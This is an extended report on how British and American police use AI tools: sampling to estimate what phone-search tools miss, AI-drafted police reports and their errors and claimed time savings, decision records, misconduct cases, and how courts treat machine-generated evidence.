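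Research on network security provides more evidence on missed items. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using language models to sort alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. The best method dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from real attacks. Its other scores imply that almost everything it flagged was a real attack, so a person who read only the flagged alerts would have thought it worked very well.

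In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the best system caught 75% of suspicious money-laundering alerts, and 53% of the alerts it flagged were suspicious. Simple rules caught slightly more, 78%, but only 18% of their flags were right. A language model without retrieval caught 60%, and 31% of its flags were right. The best system's main advantage over the rules was far fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of work, but it still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

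An AI tool's citations can be correct but incomplete. In *PSEBench* (2026), leading models assessed reports of harm to patients and had to cite the rules that applied. Between 74% and 89% of their citations were correct, but they covered only 52–68% of the applicable rules. Checking every citation would not have revealed the missing ones.

### Checking for missed messages

Khatiwala and colleagues processed 2,000 rows of phone data with a language model. It extracted 42 items, 40 of them correctly. They also reported that it found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this by assuming that it had missed nothing. An investigator can estimate how much the tool missed by reading a random sample of what it did not flag.

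Suppose the tool flags 2,000 of the phone's 100,000 messages. The detective reads them all and finds 400 relevant ones. She then reads 300 messages drawn at random from the other 98,000, and none is relevant.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of the unflagged messages were relevant, a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, she can rule out only rates above about 1%, or 980 messages. In that worst case, the phone would hold 1,380 relevant messages, and the tool would have found 400 of them, or 29%.

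A larger clean sample gives much better assurance. The highest rate that remains possible is approximately three divided by the sample size.

| Unflagged messages read, none relevant | Relevant messages the tool may have missed | Minimum share found | Reading time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Up to about 980 | 29% | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | Up to about 294 | 58% | Nearly 3 hours |
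| 3,000 | Up to about 98 | 80% | Over 8 hours |

These are limits, and the tool may have missed nothing. If one of the first 300 messages is relevant, the limit rises to about 1,540 and the minimum share found drops to 21%. She should then change the search and test it again on a new sample. Drawing new samples from the same search until one contains no relevant messages would make the result meaningless.

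The calculation depends on the reader recognising relevant messages. "Usual place, 9" could pass as small talk. An overall sample can also fail to reveal that the tool performs poorly on one kind of material. If 5,000 of the unflagged messages are in Romanian, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them, so the detective should draw a separate sample from each important language or type of file.

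Sampling measures how much a tool misses, but even a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a single alibi message, so the detective has to search for that message deliberately.

### Searching against the theory

A detective can word a query so that it assumes the answer she expects. "When did he and Daniel plan the robbery?" retrieves messages that resemble a plan and misses those about the evening he spent at his sister's. If the tool then identifies "D" in the messages as Daniel, she may use that in her next question, and each search will seem to confirm the one before. One of the 13 officers in *A Ronin Without a Master* admitted that "like any human being, we can suffer from tunnel vision".

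A small change in the wording of an instruction can change what an AI tool includes in a summary. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives an example in which a model received the same data with two instructions, "summarize suspicious behavior" and "summarize all activity". Only one of the summaries included important signs of an intruder moving through a network. The survey doesn't name a source for this example, so it is only an illustration, but a police force could easily test its own tool in the same way.

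A better method is to start from innocent explanations and work out what traces each would leave. For the robbery, the detective might write this before her first search:

| If this were true | The phone might contain | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| He was somewhere else | A taxi booking, a payment, a photograph, "nearly home" | Everything from that evening, in every app |
| "D" is not Daniel | A surname, a family nickname, a different address | The whole conversation with that number |
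| Someone else had the phone | "Who's this?" or a sudden change of style | Messages and calls just before and after |
| The message was a joke | An earlier exchange on the same subject | The conversation from its beginning |
| Other people planned it | The same words in chats with other contacts | Search results for those words, with no names in the query |

An investigator can also ask the tool for the strongest evidence against her theory. This takes seconds and is worth doing, but it uses the same retrieval system as her other queries and can miss the same messages. A colleague who doesn't know the suspect's name could write some of the queries, which takes longer but keeps her theory out of the wording. The audit trail should keep every query, including those that found nothing, because police have a duty to pursue lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect.

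The third explanation is easy to forget because a summary will usually say "he wrote" a message when the data show only that his phone sent it. A specialist told Ng and colleagues that automated tools confirm that a file is present but "don't explain the nature of how that file came to be". In one case in *A Ronin Without a Master*, an officer found the same covert photographs on several linked devices. He confirmed with the network provider whose phone it was, matched the coordinates to where the offences happened, and established that the device had taken the pictures rather than downloaded them. A summary can suggest checks like these, but someone still has to do them.

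### What specialists and officers trust

Ng and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists with an average of more than eight years' experience. The specialists welcomed AI for sorting images and for a first pass through the data, but called it "not the silver bullet" and worried about over-reliance and unknown success rates. One described the basic worry as "have we missed something?" The journal received the paper in November 2023, so these views predate most of the tools described here, but the worry about missed material still fits the evidence from 2026.

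The specialists also struggled to test their tools. One said the technology moves so fast that a validation is out of date by the time someone has written it up. Vendors were unwilling to share how their products work. The specialists wanted a single national process, which seems sensible because 43 forces would otherwise repeat the same tests.

They also had doubts about the officers they work for. One recalled colleagues on a search mistaking a television remote control for a server. Some officers seized a phone and assumed it held everything, when the suspect could log in from another device after release and delete the data.

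The 13 officers were often just as critical of their own side. One said the reviewer's lack of understanding was among the biggest threats to digital investigations. Officers also pointed out that some location data are far more precise than others. Satellite positioning can place a phone within about ten metres, while phone-mast records and internet addresses are more ambiguous. A summary such as "he was at the shop at 9.04" hides this difference, so summaries should specify the kind of data behind every location.

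Both studies recruited people partly through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and the samples are too small to show how common these views are. The studies do identify a difficulty that language models could ease or worsen. An officer who can't interpret an extraction can now get an answer in plain English, which is a real improvement on leaving the USB stick unread. But she is also least able to notice when the answer is wrong, and she may no longer feel the need to ask a specialist.

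### Less exposure to abuse material

Software that sorts child abuse images helps staff even if it is no more accurate than they are, because they have to view fewer images. The specialists' cases mostly involved indecent images, sexual abuse and grooming. Ng and colleagues cite research in which forensic investigators had more anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress than other police staff. Database matching already spares staff from viewing known images, and a classifier could also sort new ones.

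Ng and colleagues also mention simpler features in the program Griffeye, which groups similar images, plays videos without sound by default and has timers for breaks. The specialists said automation can reduce trauma, especially by removing the need to grade every image by hand. *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council, lists among the projects under way a tool to identify and categorise abuse images, partly to reduce exposure to them.

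The benefit is real, because the harm is well documented and it is obvious how the software reduces it, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Ng and colleagues rely on specialists' accounts and the products' features, and the NPCC describes an aim. Neither measured how many fewer images people viewed or whether their health improved. A tool that halves the images in each case won't reduce anyone's exposure if managers then assign twice as many cases. Forces could measure exposure fairly easily by having the software count the images and minutes that each person views.

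A classifier's mistakes can also harm the children in the images. One specialist feared that a program trained mainly on pictures of white children would fail to grade images of Black or brown children. If the program classes such an image as harmless, nobody looks for the child. Someone therefore still has to check a sample of the discarded images, even though this slightly reduces how much the tool protects staff from seeing harmful material.

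### The College of Policing's evaluation

British forces have adopted these tools faster than anyone has evaluated them. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* began in January 2026, with the consultancy Crest Advisory as a partner, and was due to finish in April. It aimed to compare the tools' functions and costs, learn how a small group of forces had introduced them, and develop standard measures for later studies. The College says that most of the forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, but that future decisions need more robust evidence.

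On 4 June 2026 the project's page still had no findings and described the participating forces as "yet to be determined". The College does not appear to have published a report since. Even a finished report would not answer the main question, because the project is a process evaluation, designed to examine how forces introduce a tool and to prepare for later impact studies.

In June, the government announced that PoliceAI's pilots would run in up to ten forces in 2026–27 and promised independent tests of accuracy and bias. The Northumbria report also calls for independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition.

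The trials could supply much of the missing evidence at little cost. Each force could run its tool on a few closed cases, read a large random sample of the unflagged messages, and publish how many relevant ones it found. Hours saved are easier to count, but they don't measure what the tool missed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out that a system that dismissed every security alert would leave its reviewers with no work but would miss every attack.

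## Drafting reports and decision records with generative AI

After the searches and checks, someone has to record what happened and why. Generative AI, software that produces new text, can now do much of that writing. Nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, according to Fradella and White's *AI is writing police reports* (2026), so the officer's report is often the main account used to settle a case.

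An error that a language model adds to a witness statement can help either the prosecution or the defence. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 risks of using language models in policing in England and Wales. If a model adds a detail to a weak statement, prosecutors may charge someone they otherwise would not have charged. If it adds one to a strong statement, the defence may spot the addition and use it to discredit a truthful witness.

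### From the recording to the signature

Some drafting tools work from facts that the officer types in, and others interview the officer aloud. The most ambitious start from body-camera recordings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The best known of these is Draft One. Axon, an American company and the market leader in police body cameras, released it in April 2024.

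*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how an officer drafts a report with the software. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. The software transcribes the recording's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving gaps for details the officer must supply. The officer then edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

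Suppose the officer who stopped the first shop robber had his camera running. He saw the man drop something behind a bin but didn't say so aloud. When he asked about a roll of banknotes, the man answered, "That ain't mine, it's my mate's."

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the officer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The audio contains no trace of the dropped object | Which events made no sound, or happened before the camera was on |
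| Transcript | "That ain't mine" becomes "That's mine" | The audio itself, for every quotation, name and number, and for who was speaking |
| Draft | "My mate" becomes "his accomplice" | Each sentence against the recording, especially conclusions that nobody voiced |
| Signed report | The object behind the bin is missing | The whole report against his own notes |

Comparing the draft with the transcript would not reveal a transcription error, because both would contain it. These errors also affect some speakers more than others. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley (2024) cites studies in which speech recognition did much worse on African American English.

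### Why a draft is hard to check

Absurd errors in AI-drafted police reports are less dangerous than plausible ones because an officer would notice them before signing. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

An Australian test of Draft One in October 2026 produced a more worrying draft. Fradella and White, citing Australia's ABC News, report that it described someone with a hidden firearm as having "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. A reader would expect such a sentence in a report about a hidden gun and couldn't tell from the wording that it was false. The officer who caught the error was trying the tool on an old case and had reason to look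 for mistakes, but an officer at the end of a night shift might well have missed it.

Events missing from a draft are even harder to notice, because there is no sentence to question. The deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, told a local broadcaster that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera would not know, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Officers can learn to describe what they see as they go, as the trainers in Manchester, New Hampshire, taught. This works for a dropped object but is a lot to ask of someone in a struggle, and saying "he's reaching for something" also puts the officer's interpretation on the recording. Some newer systems analyse the video as well, but they can't recover a smell or what the officer feared.

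The draft can also change what the officer remembers. According to Fortune (2024), a police sergeant in Oklahoma City said his first draft was "100% accurate". It included another officer's mention of the colour of a car, which he didn't remember hearing. That detail may be correct and useful, but if he signs it as part of his own account, a reader will think he remembered it. Stanley objects that the recording and the officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence, and that a report generated from the recording leaves only the recording and a summary of it.

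Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired participants' memory and influenced how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching the body-camera footage both helped. The article describes these safeguards as "largely effective", but the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), claims only "partial protection".

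These participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there would presumably remember it better when checking the draft, though he may have attended other calls before reading it.

Generative AI can influence witnesses in the same way. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then wrote a statement with the help of GPT. Those who used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly than those whose version followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. Nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the study can't show whether GPT made anyone's memory worse. An earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues, which the paper summarises, did include a group without AI, and witnesses interviewed by a generative chatbot formed more false memories than that group.

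Finally, officers get used to good drafts. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warned colleagues that an officer may check the first few reports line by line but stop after dozens that seem accurate, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). He offered no data, but automation bias in other settings gives good reason to believe him.

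### Whether drafting saves time

Axon's advertising includes a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, Axon has since used customer surveys to estimate a total saving of about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, or about half an hour per report.

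Adams and colleagues tested the claim with a randomised trial in Manchester. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time spent on 755 reports using the records system, which logs when an officer opens and submits each report. They found no significant difference between the groups. Reports there had previously taken an average of 55 minutes, so a saving like the one in Fort Collins would have been about 45 minutes per report.

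The trial's main estimate is weaker evidence than this summary suggests. It was a saving of 30 minutes, but the times varied so much that the margin of error was about 78 minutes either way, so on its own the result is compatible with a very large saving. The additional analyses are much more informative. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, the AI-assisted reports took about 2% less time, with a likely range from 20% less to 20% more. Among reports finished within four hours, they took two minutes longer, with a likely range from six minutes less to ten minutes more. Taken together, the results are compatible with a saving of a few minutes, but not with the saving advertised.

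| Where | Who measured, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Officers' own estimates, which Axon advertises | 82% less time |
| Axon's customers | Axon's customer surveys | About 30 minutes saved per report |
| Heber City, Utah | One sergeant's estimate | 6–8 hours saved per week |
| Manchester, New Hampshire | Researchers and a police lieutenant, from computer timestamps | No significant difference |
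| Anchorage, Alaska | The department, in a three-month trial | No significant saving |
| Hertfordshire, England (a different tool) | Open University researchers, from interviews and process data | 18.5 minutes longer per incident |

The favourable figures all come from people's impressions. In a follow-up survey in Manchester, 48% of the officers who had used the tool reported saving time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Matt Barter, the lieutenant who worked on the trial, thinks it felt faster because there was "a lot less thinking to do". But officers who had not used the tool rated its speed and usefulness about as highly as those who had, so the good ratings may reflect expectation more than experience.

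Officers spent the time they saved on checking and correcting the drafts. Draft One also did not enter people or property into the records system, so officers still had to do that themselves. Anchorage cited the time spent checking and correcting when it decided not to keep the tool, and Manchester also dropped it in 2024. Both used versions built on models that are now well out of date. Drafts from a better model should need fewer corrections, but an officer who checks them properly will still have to replay the recording.

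Phoenix police are running a 90-day pilot of Draft One until the end of 2026. They will track overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing reports, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). That list doesn't include errors, so if writing time falls, the department won't know whether the tool improved or officers stopped reading its drafts.

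### How accurate the reports are

In the best test of quality so far, Adams et al. gave a set of 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 supervisors who didn't know which reports involved AI. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying these. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but found no significant difference in overall quality. They approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

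The accuracy result only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of six ratings, so chance could explain it, although all six leaned the same way. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed rather than counting errors. The approval rate is more troubling, because supervisors noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete, as reports built only on audio are bound to be, and approved them anyway. A force therefore can't assume that a sergeant's review will catch what the officer missed.

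Two more favourable findings came from people who knew more about the tool or had an interest in it. Manchester's supervisors told Boehme and colleagues that the quality and completeness of reports had noticeably improved, but they worked in the department that ran the trial. Axon compared 80 Draft One narratives with 200 written by officers alone and found them similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon's study deserves some weight, but the company has also promoted the 82% figure.

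Police records from 2026 describe more basic mistakes. Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, another Axon product, which fills in names and other details on forms. According to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, it made mistakes with names and number plates even when people stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product, which is a fair point, but officers were using it in their work.

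Britain has tried AI on witness statements, where the wording matters even more. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a tool called ADA at Hertfordshire Constabulary. After an officer interviews a victim of domestic abuse by video, ADA drafts a statement from the audio in two or three minutes. A statement should be in the witness's own words, including any swearing, which most transcription tools remove. ADA's statements were mainly academic in style and used words that witnesses don't normally use. They also contained small omissions and errors, including some invented content. ADA helped officers who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it. The evaluation covers only the first version of the tool, which the developers had rebuilt by the time the evaluation was published.

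A witness who has just described an assault may also be in no state to argue about phrasing. She has to agree to the text before she signs it electronically, so the officer should read it to her slowly and ask what is wrong with it. This is more likely to bring out corrections than asking whether the text is all right.

### The record of reasons

Anyone with footage of an event can check a report against it, but footage doesn't show why an investigator chose one course over another. British detectives in serious cases keep a decision log, often called a policy file, that records each decision, the information available at the time and the reasons. Months later, a supervisor, a court or a bereaved family may need to know what the detective was thinking.

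Suppose the detective in the shop robbery decides to wait before arresting the man the face search found. She might write: "Not arresting yet. The only links are the face match and the shopkeeper's pick. Phone location due Thursday. Risk: he may get rid of the jacket." If she asks a language model to justify the same decision, it might write: "I have carefully considered necessity, proportionality and all reasonable alternatives." The model's version sounds more professional, but it would fit almost any decision, and she may have considered none of those things. Like the plausible explanations that models give for their own outputs, it hides the actual reasoning, which in this case is a person's.

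Writing down the reasons for a decision also makes officers decide more carefully. Stanley, drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, argues that having to justify a stop or a search in writing reminds officers of the limits on their power. A detective who can't think of a reason learns that her decision may not be justified, and she loses that warning if software supplies a reason for her.

Some uses of AI in decision records are harmless. An investigator can use it to transcribe a dictated entry or correct its spelling. She can also ask it which options she has overlooked, provided that she records having asked and does so before deciding, since nothing the model produces afterwards can be one of her reasons for the decision.

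In 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), a police watchdog, began investigating a Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct, which has not been proved. The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive case data (IOPC, 2026). In May 2025, the force had authorised Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody gave it operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the matter to the watchdog on 23 June 2026. The investigation started in August and concerns a senior detective, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over 'inappropriate' use of AI* (2026). The watchdog has since urged police chiefs to review their AI policies.

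The force's conditions were hard to follow in any case. They allowed officers to draft crime reports with generative AI but banned the use of operational or personal data, and an officer can hardly write a useful crime report without such data.

Derbyshire Constabulary also opened a criminal inquiry in June 2026 into whether an officer used AI to generate or alter evidential material in a number of cases. The allegations could amount to perverting the course of justice, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence*. The force removed the officer from frontline duties but had made no arrests and did not say what the material was. Prosecutors were contacting the courts and defence teams in cases that might be affected. Neither the watchdog nor the force has publicly connected this inquiry, which concerns whether evidence was genuine, with the misconduct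 investigation into who did the detective's reasoning.

West Midlands Police has acknowledged using false information generated by AI. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, after the force advised that their presence was high-risk. The force's case mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that the mistake had come from Copilot, an AI assistant. He retired that month.

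The fictitious match was only one of the faults in the force's case. The police inspectorate also found confirmation bias, with the force looking for material to support a ban it already favoured. This probably explains why nobody caught the error, which a quick look at a fixture list would have exposed. The force also lacked a reliable record of where the claim had come from. With one, its chief would not have given Parliament the wrong answer. Noting a source beside each factual claim would have exposed the error and provided that record.

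Some reports, such as those on the use of force, record both what happened and why the officer acted. Courts judging that decision consider what the officer perceived and feared at that moment, which a language model cannot observe. Police1 reported that, in a lawsuit over immigration enforcement in Chicago, a federal judge questioned agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report.

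### Comparing the safeguards

Draft One can insert an obvious error that the officer must find and remove. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes one from Warren, Michigan, in which a suspect "was absolved by presenting a convincing alibi involving a time loop". This tests whether the officer read the draft, but not whether he compared it with the recording, because he can spot the error without it. A plausible error, such as the wrong colour of jacket, would be a far better test, but the software would have to block the report until the officer found it.

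Departments can also require a minimum amount of editing, which Warren set at 10% of the narrative. In a 500-word report, an officer could meet that minimum by editing 50 words about the weather without correcting a reversed statement about threats.

Many departments don't use even these safeguards. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) found that the departments whose records it obtained had almost uniformly turned them off. Axon also set Draft One by default to exclude felonies and arrests, but an executive said most agencies were using it for everything, according to Stanley. Limiting it to minor incidents would be less cautious than it sounds, because in minor cases the report is often the only account besides the defendant's.

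The best way to protect the officer's memory is to have him give his own account before he sees the draft. Stanley suggests that officers dictate what happened, let software transcribe and tidy it, and keep the audio. A three-minute dictation would capture the object behind the bin and show later what the officer knew without the draft's help. Dictating loses some of the promised speed, and an officer can still misremember or lie. But it is the only safeguard here that preserves a second source of evidence, and forces could adopt it without waiting for better software.

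Keeping the first draft also lets anyone see what the model wrote and what the officer changed. Stanley reports that an Axon executive told prosecutors the company did not store the original draft "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF studied the product and concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit its use. Police reasonably worry that a defence lawyer could embarrass an officer with errors he had already corrected, but those corrections are also the best proof that he checked the draft. Without the drafts, a department can't count how often its tool is wrong.

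Labels disclosing the use of AI are easier to add but reveal less. Axon included one by default but told Lafayette's police, "You can easily turn this off", and they did. A Lafayette captain wrote that he could "almost guarantee" that AI-assisted reports had figured in plea deals, so some defendants there may have pleaded guilty without knowing that AI had helped write the reports.

Even when a report is labelled as AI-assisted, the reader may not learn what the AI did. In November 2026 an Arizona court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released a drink-driving suspect because he couldn't tell which parts of the trooper's statement the AI had written, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to the label, everything came from the trooper's own account, but that account was not attached. In a second case he found grounds for the minor charges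 but gave the AI-assisted narrative limited weight. Local police know of no other commissioner there who takes this view.

The county's prosecutors responded with a longer draft label, in which the officer declares that AI was "solely" a writing aid and that he provided all the facts himself. That could be true if the AI only tidied up his dictation, but an officer who used Draft One could not honestly sign it, because the model takes its facts from the recording.

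Two American states require some of these safeguards. Utah was the first to require police to disclose that AI helped write a report. California followed in October 2025 with SB 524, which requires a label and an audit trail identifying who used the AI, according to The Good Men Project. The law also requires the officer to sign that the facts are correct and the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which largely addresses the concern about corrected errors. However, the law does not require officers to give an account from memory before reading the draft, so they can comply fully and still base their recollection on it.

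Some prosecutors prefer a ban. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has told police not to use AI to write narrative reports. Its reasons include drafts that confused witnesses' names and placed officers at scenes they never attended, according to DonanımHaber. A ban is the simplest rule and protects memory completely if officers obey it, but it gives up the help that weaker writers got in Hertfordshire. Prosecutors will also struggle to enforce it by reading the reports, since 92 experienced supervisors could not tell which reports AI had helped to write.

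## Showing a court how the tool was used

A case may reach trial a year or more after a detective ran a face search. By then the vendor may have updated the tool, the database will contain new photographs, and the reviewers probably won't remember why they rejected a particular face. If a defence lawyer asks how the tool was used, the detective needs the audit trail, which is the stored record of what went into the tool, what came out and what people changed.

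### One page for one search

For the face search in the corner-shop robbery, the record could fit on a page. The details here are invented.

| Item | Entry | What the defence may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Face-search program, version 4.2, run by a named operator on 5 March against that day's custody photographs | Has the program or the database changed since? |
| Input | One frame from the till camera, 21:04:17, cropped to the face; original footage kept | Did anyone alter the picture? |
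| Other searches | One, using an earlier frame; reviewers found no match | Did police keep searching until they got a face they liked? |
| Settings | No threshold; 20 candidates | Would a list have come back even if the robber wasn't in the database? |
| Full output | All 20 faces, scoring 0.74 to 0.58; this man third, at 0.71 | Who were the other 19? |
| Human review | Two reviewers worked separately, without scores. Both marked this man "possible match"; one also marked candidate 7 | Did they really agree? |
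| Changes | That reviewer withdrew candidate 7 after seeing the scores | Did the scores change her mind? |
| Reasons | Ear and hairline agree; still too blurred to show scars | What did the reviewers see? |
| Error rates | Force's test on 200 similar stills of people in the database: right person listed in 164; reviewers picked a stranger in 14 | How often does this go wrong? |
| Follow-up | Phone near the shop; car not on road cameras; candidate 7 at work in another city | Did police look for evidence against the match? |

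The defence will be most interested in candidate 7 and the missing car. A jury will probably forgive these doubts more readily if the officer recorded them, though an officer may be tempted to leave them out.

Software should fill in most of this page, so that the officer writes only the reasons and the follow-up. It should also store the tool's output, which may not be possible to reproduce later. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its record needs the exact question, the answer and the passages it drew on. The EU's AI Act requires police to keep a system's logs for at least six months, but many cases will take longer than that to reach trial.

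Error rates are the easiest entry to misstate. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 2.7% of searches at a threshold of 0.80 returned a stranger when the right person was not in the database. A prosecutor could misstate this as "the program is wrong 2.7% of the time". If police run 1,000 searches and only 100 of the people they want are in the database, the program finds 99 of them and returns a stranger in about 24 of the other 900 searches. So nearly one in five of the searches that return a name return only wrong names. The officer should state what the rate measures and leave its interpretation to an expert.

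PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, reports a similar division of labour from a discussion with specialists in policing, the AI industry, law, psychology and linguistics. Ideally, an expert explains how a tool works, and the force's records show how officers used it. The people who operate these tools often just press a button and receive a result, which doesn't qualify them to explain how the tools work. The force should already have its policy and test results on file when a trial begins.

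### A pointer to evidence, or the evidence itself

Suppose the face search leads police to a man's flat, where they find the shop's cash bag with his fingerprints on it. The prosecutor can prove the case with the bag, without having to show that the software is accurate. The police still need to keep the one-page record, give an honest account of the face search to the judge who issues the warrant, and disclose the search to the defence, which may want to know about the other candidates.

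If the prosecutor instead tells the jury that the program matched the defendant to the robber, the program's output is evidence. The prosecution should then have to show that the program works on pictures as blurred as this one, call somebody who can explain it, and give the defence a fair chance to test it. The same distinction applies to software that searches a phone. If the software finds a message, the message is the evidence and anyone can read it, but a prosecutor who gives the jury an AI summary of 100,000 messages is asking them to trust the software.

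The shopkeeper's identification is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary eyewitness evidence but came from a line-up that followed a face search. A jury that doesn't know about the search will give her choice too much weight. The prosecution should therefore disclose a search whenever the value of other evidence depends on it, even if nobody plans to mention the software in court.

### The American proposal for a federal rule

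In United States federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Experts who use AI must meet this test too, but it doesn't clearly cover witnesses who are not experts. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

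The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, had the same concern about face-search witnesses who merely "pressed the button". Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, and the Department of Justice dissented, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

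Commenters disagreed about the rule. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. A trial lawyers' association thought the rule was so broad that it could cover routine location data and surveillance footage. Some feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) objected that a rule for admitting machine output without an expert rests on the assumption that such output should be admitted at all, and quoted another group's description of the rule as a "pathway for admission".

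In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft that largely meets NACDL's objection. It covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Courts could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. Requiring an expert makes the cost problem worse. In a criminal trial the prosecution would pay first, but a defendant would still need an expert to reply.

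The draft's explanatory note would be useful to police even if the rule never passes. It lists what a judge should consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the other side have access to it;
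- whether the other side has received as much information as it would about a human expert's conclusion.

By these standards, a test on sharp passport photographs would do little to support a match from a blurred till-camera image. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable, but an expert could still show that it is reliable by citing studies that found a low error rate.

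The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at the committee's October 2026 panels struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would also bind only federal courts, and state courts try most American criminal cases.

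Bellin's title refers to a "hearsay solution" instead. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made them. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since nobody can cross-examine a program. But that could equally be a reason to exclude the output unless someone who can answer questions about it testifies.

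### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly. Previously, under a 1984 law, a party that wanted to use a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because of improper use, and that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal, and the presumption replaced that law in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked.

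Faulty software evidence can lead to wrongful convictions, as the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's faulty figures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

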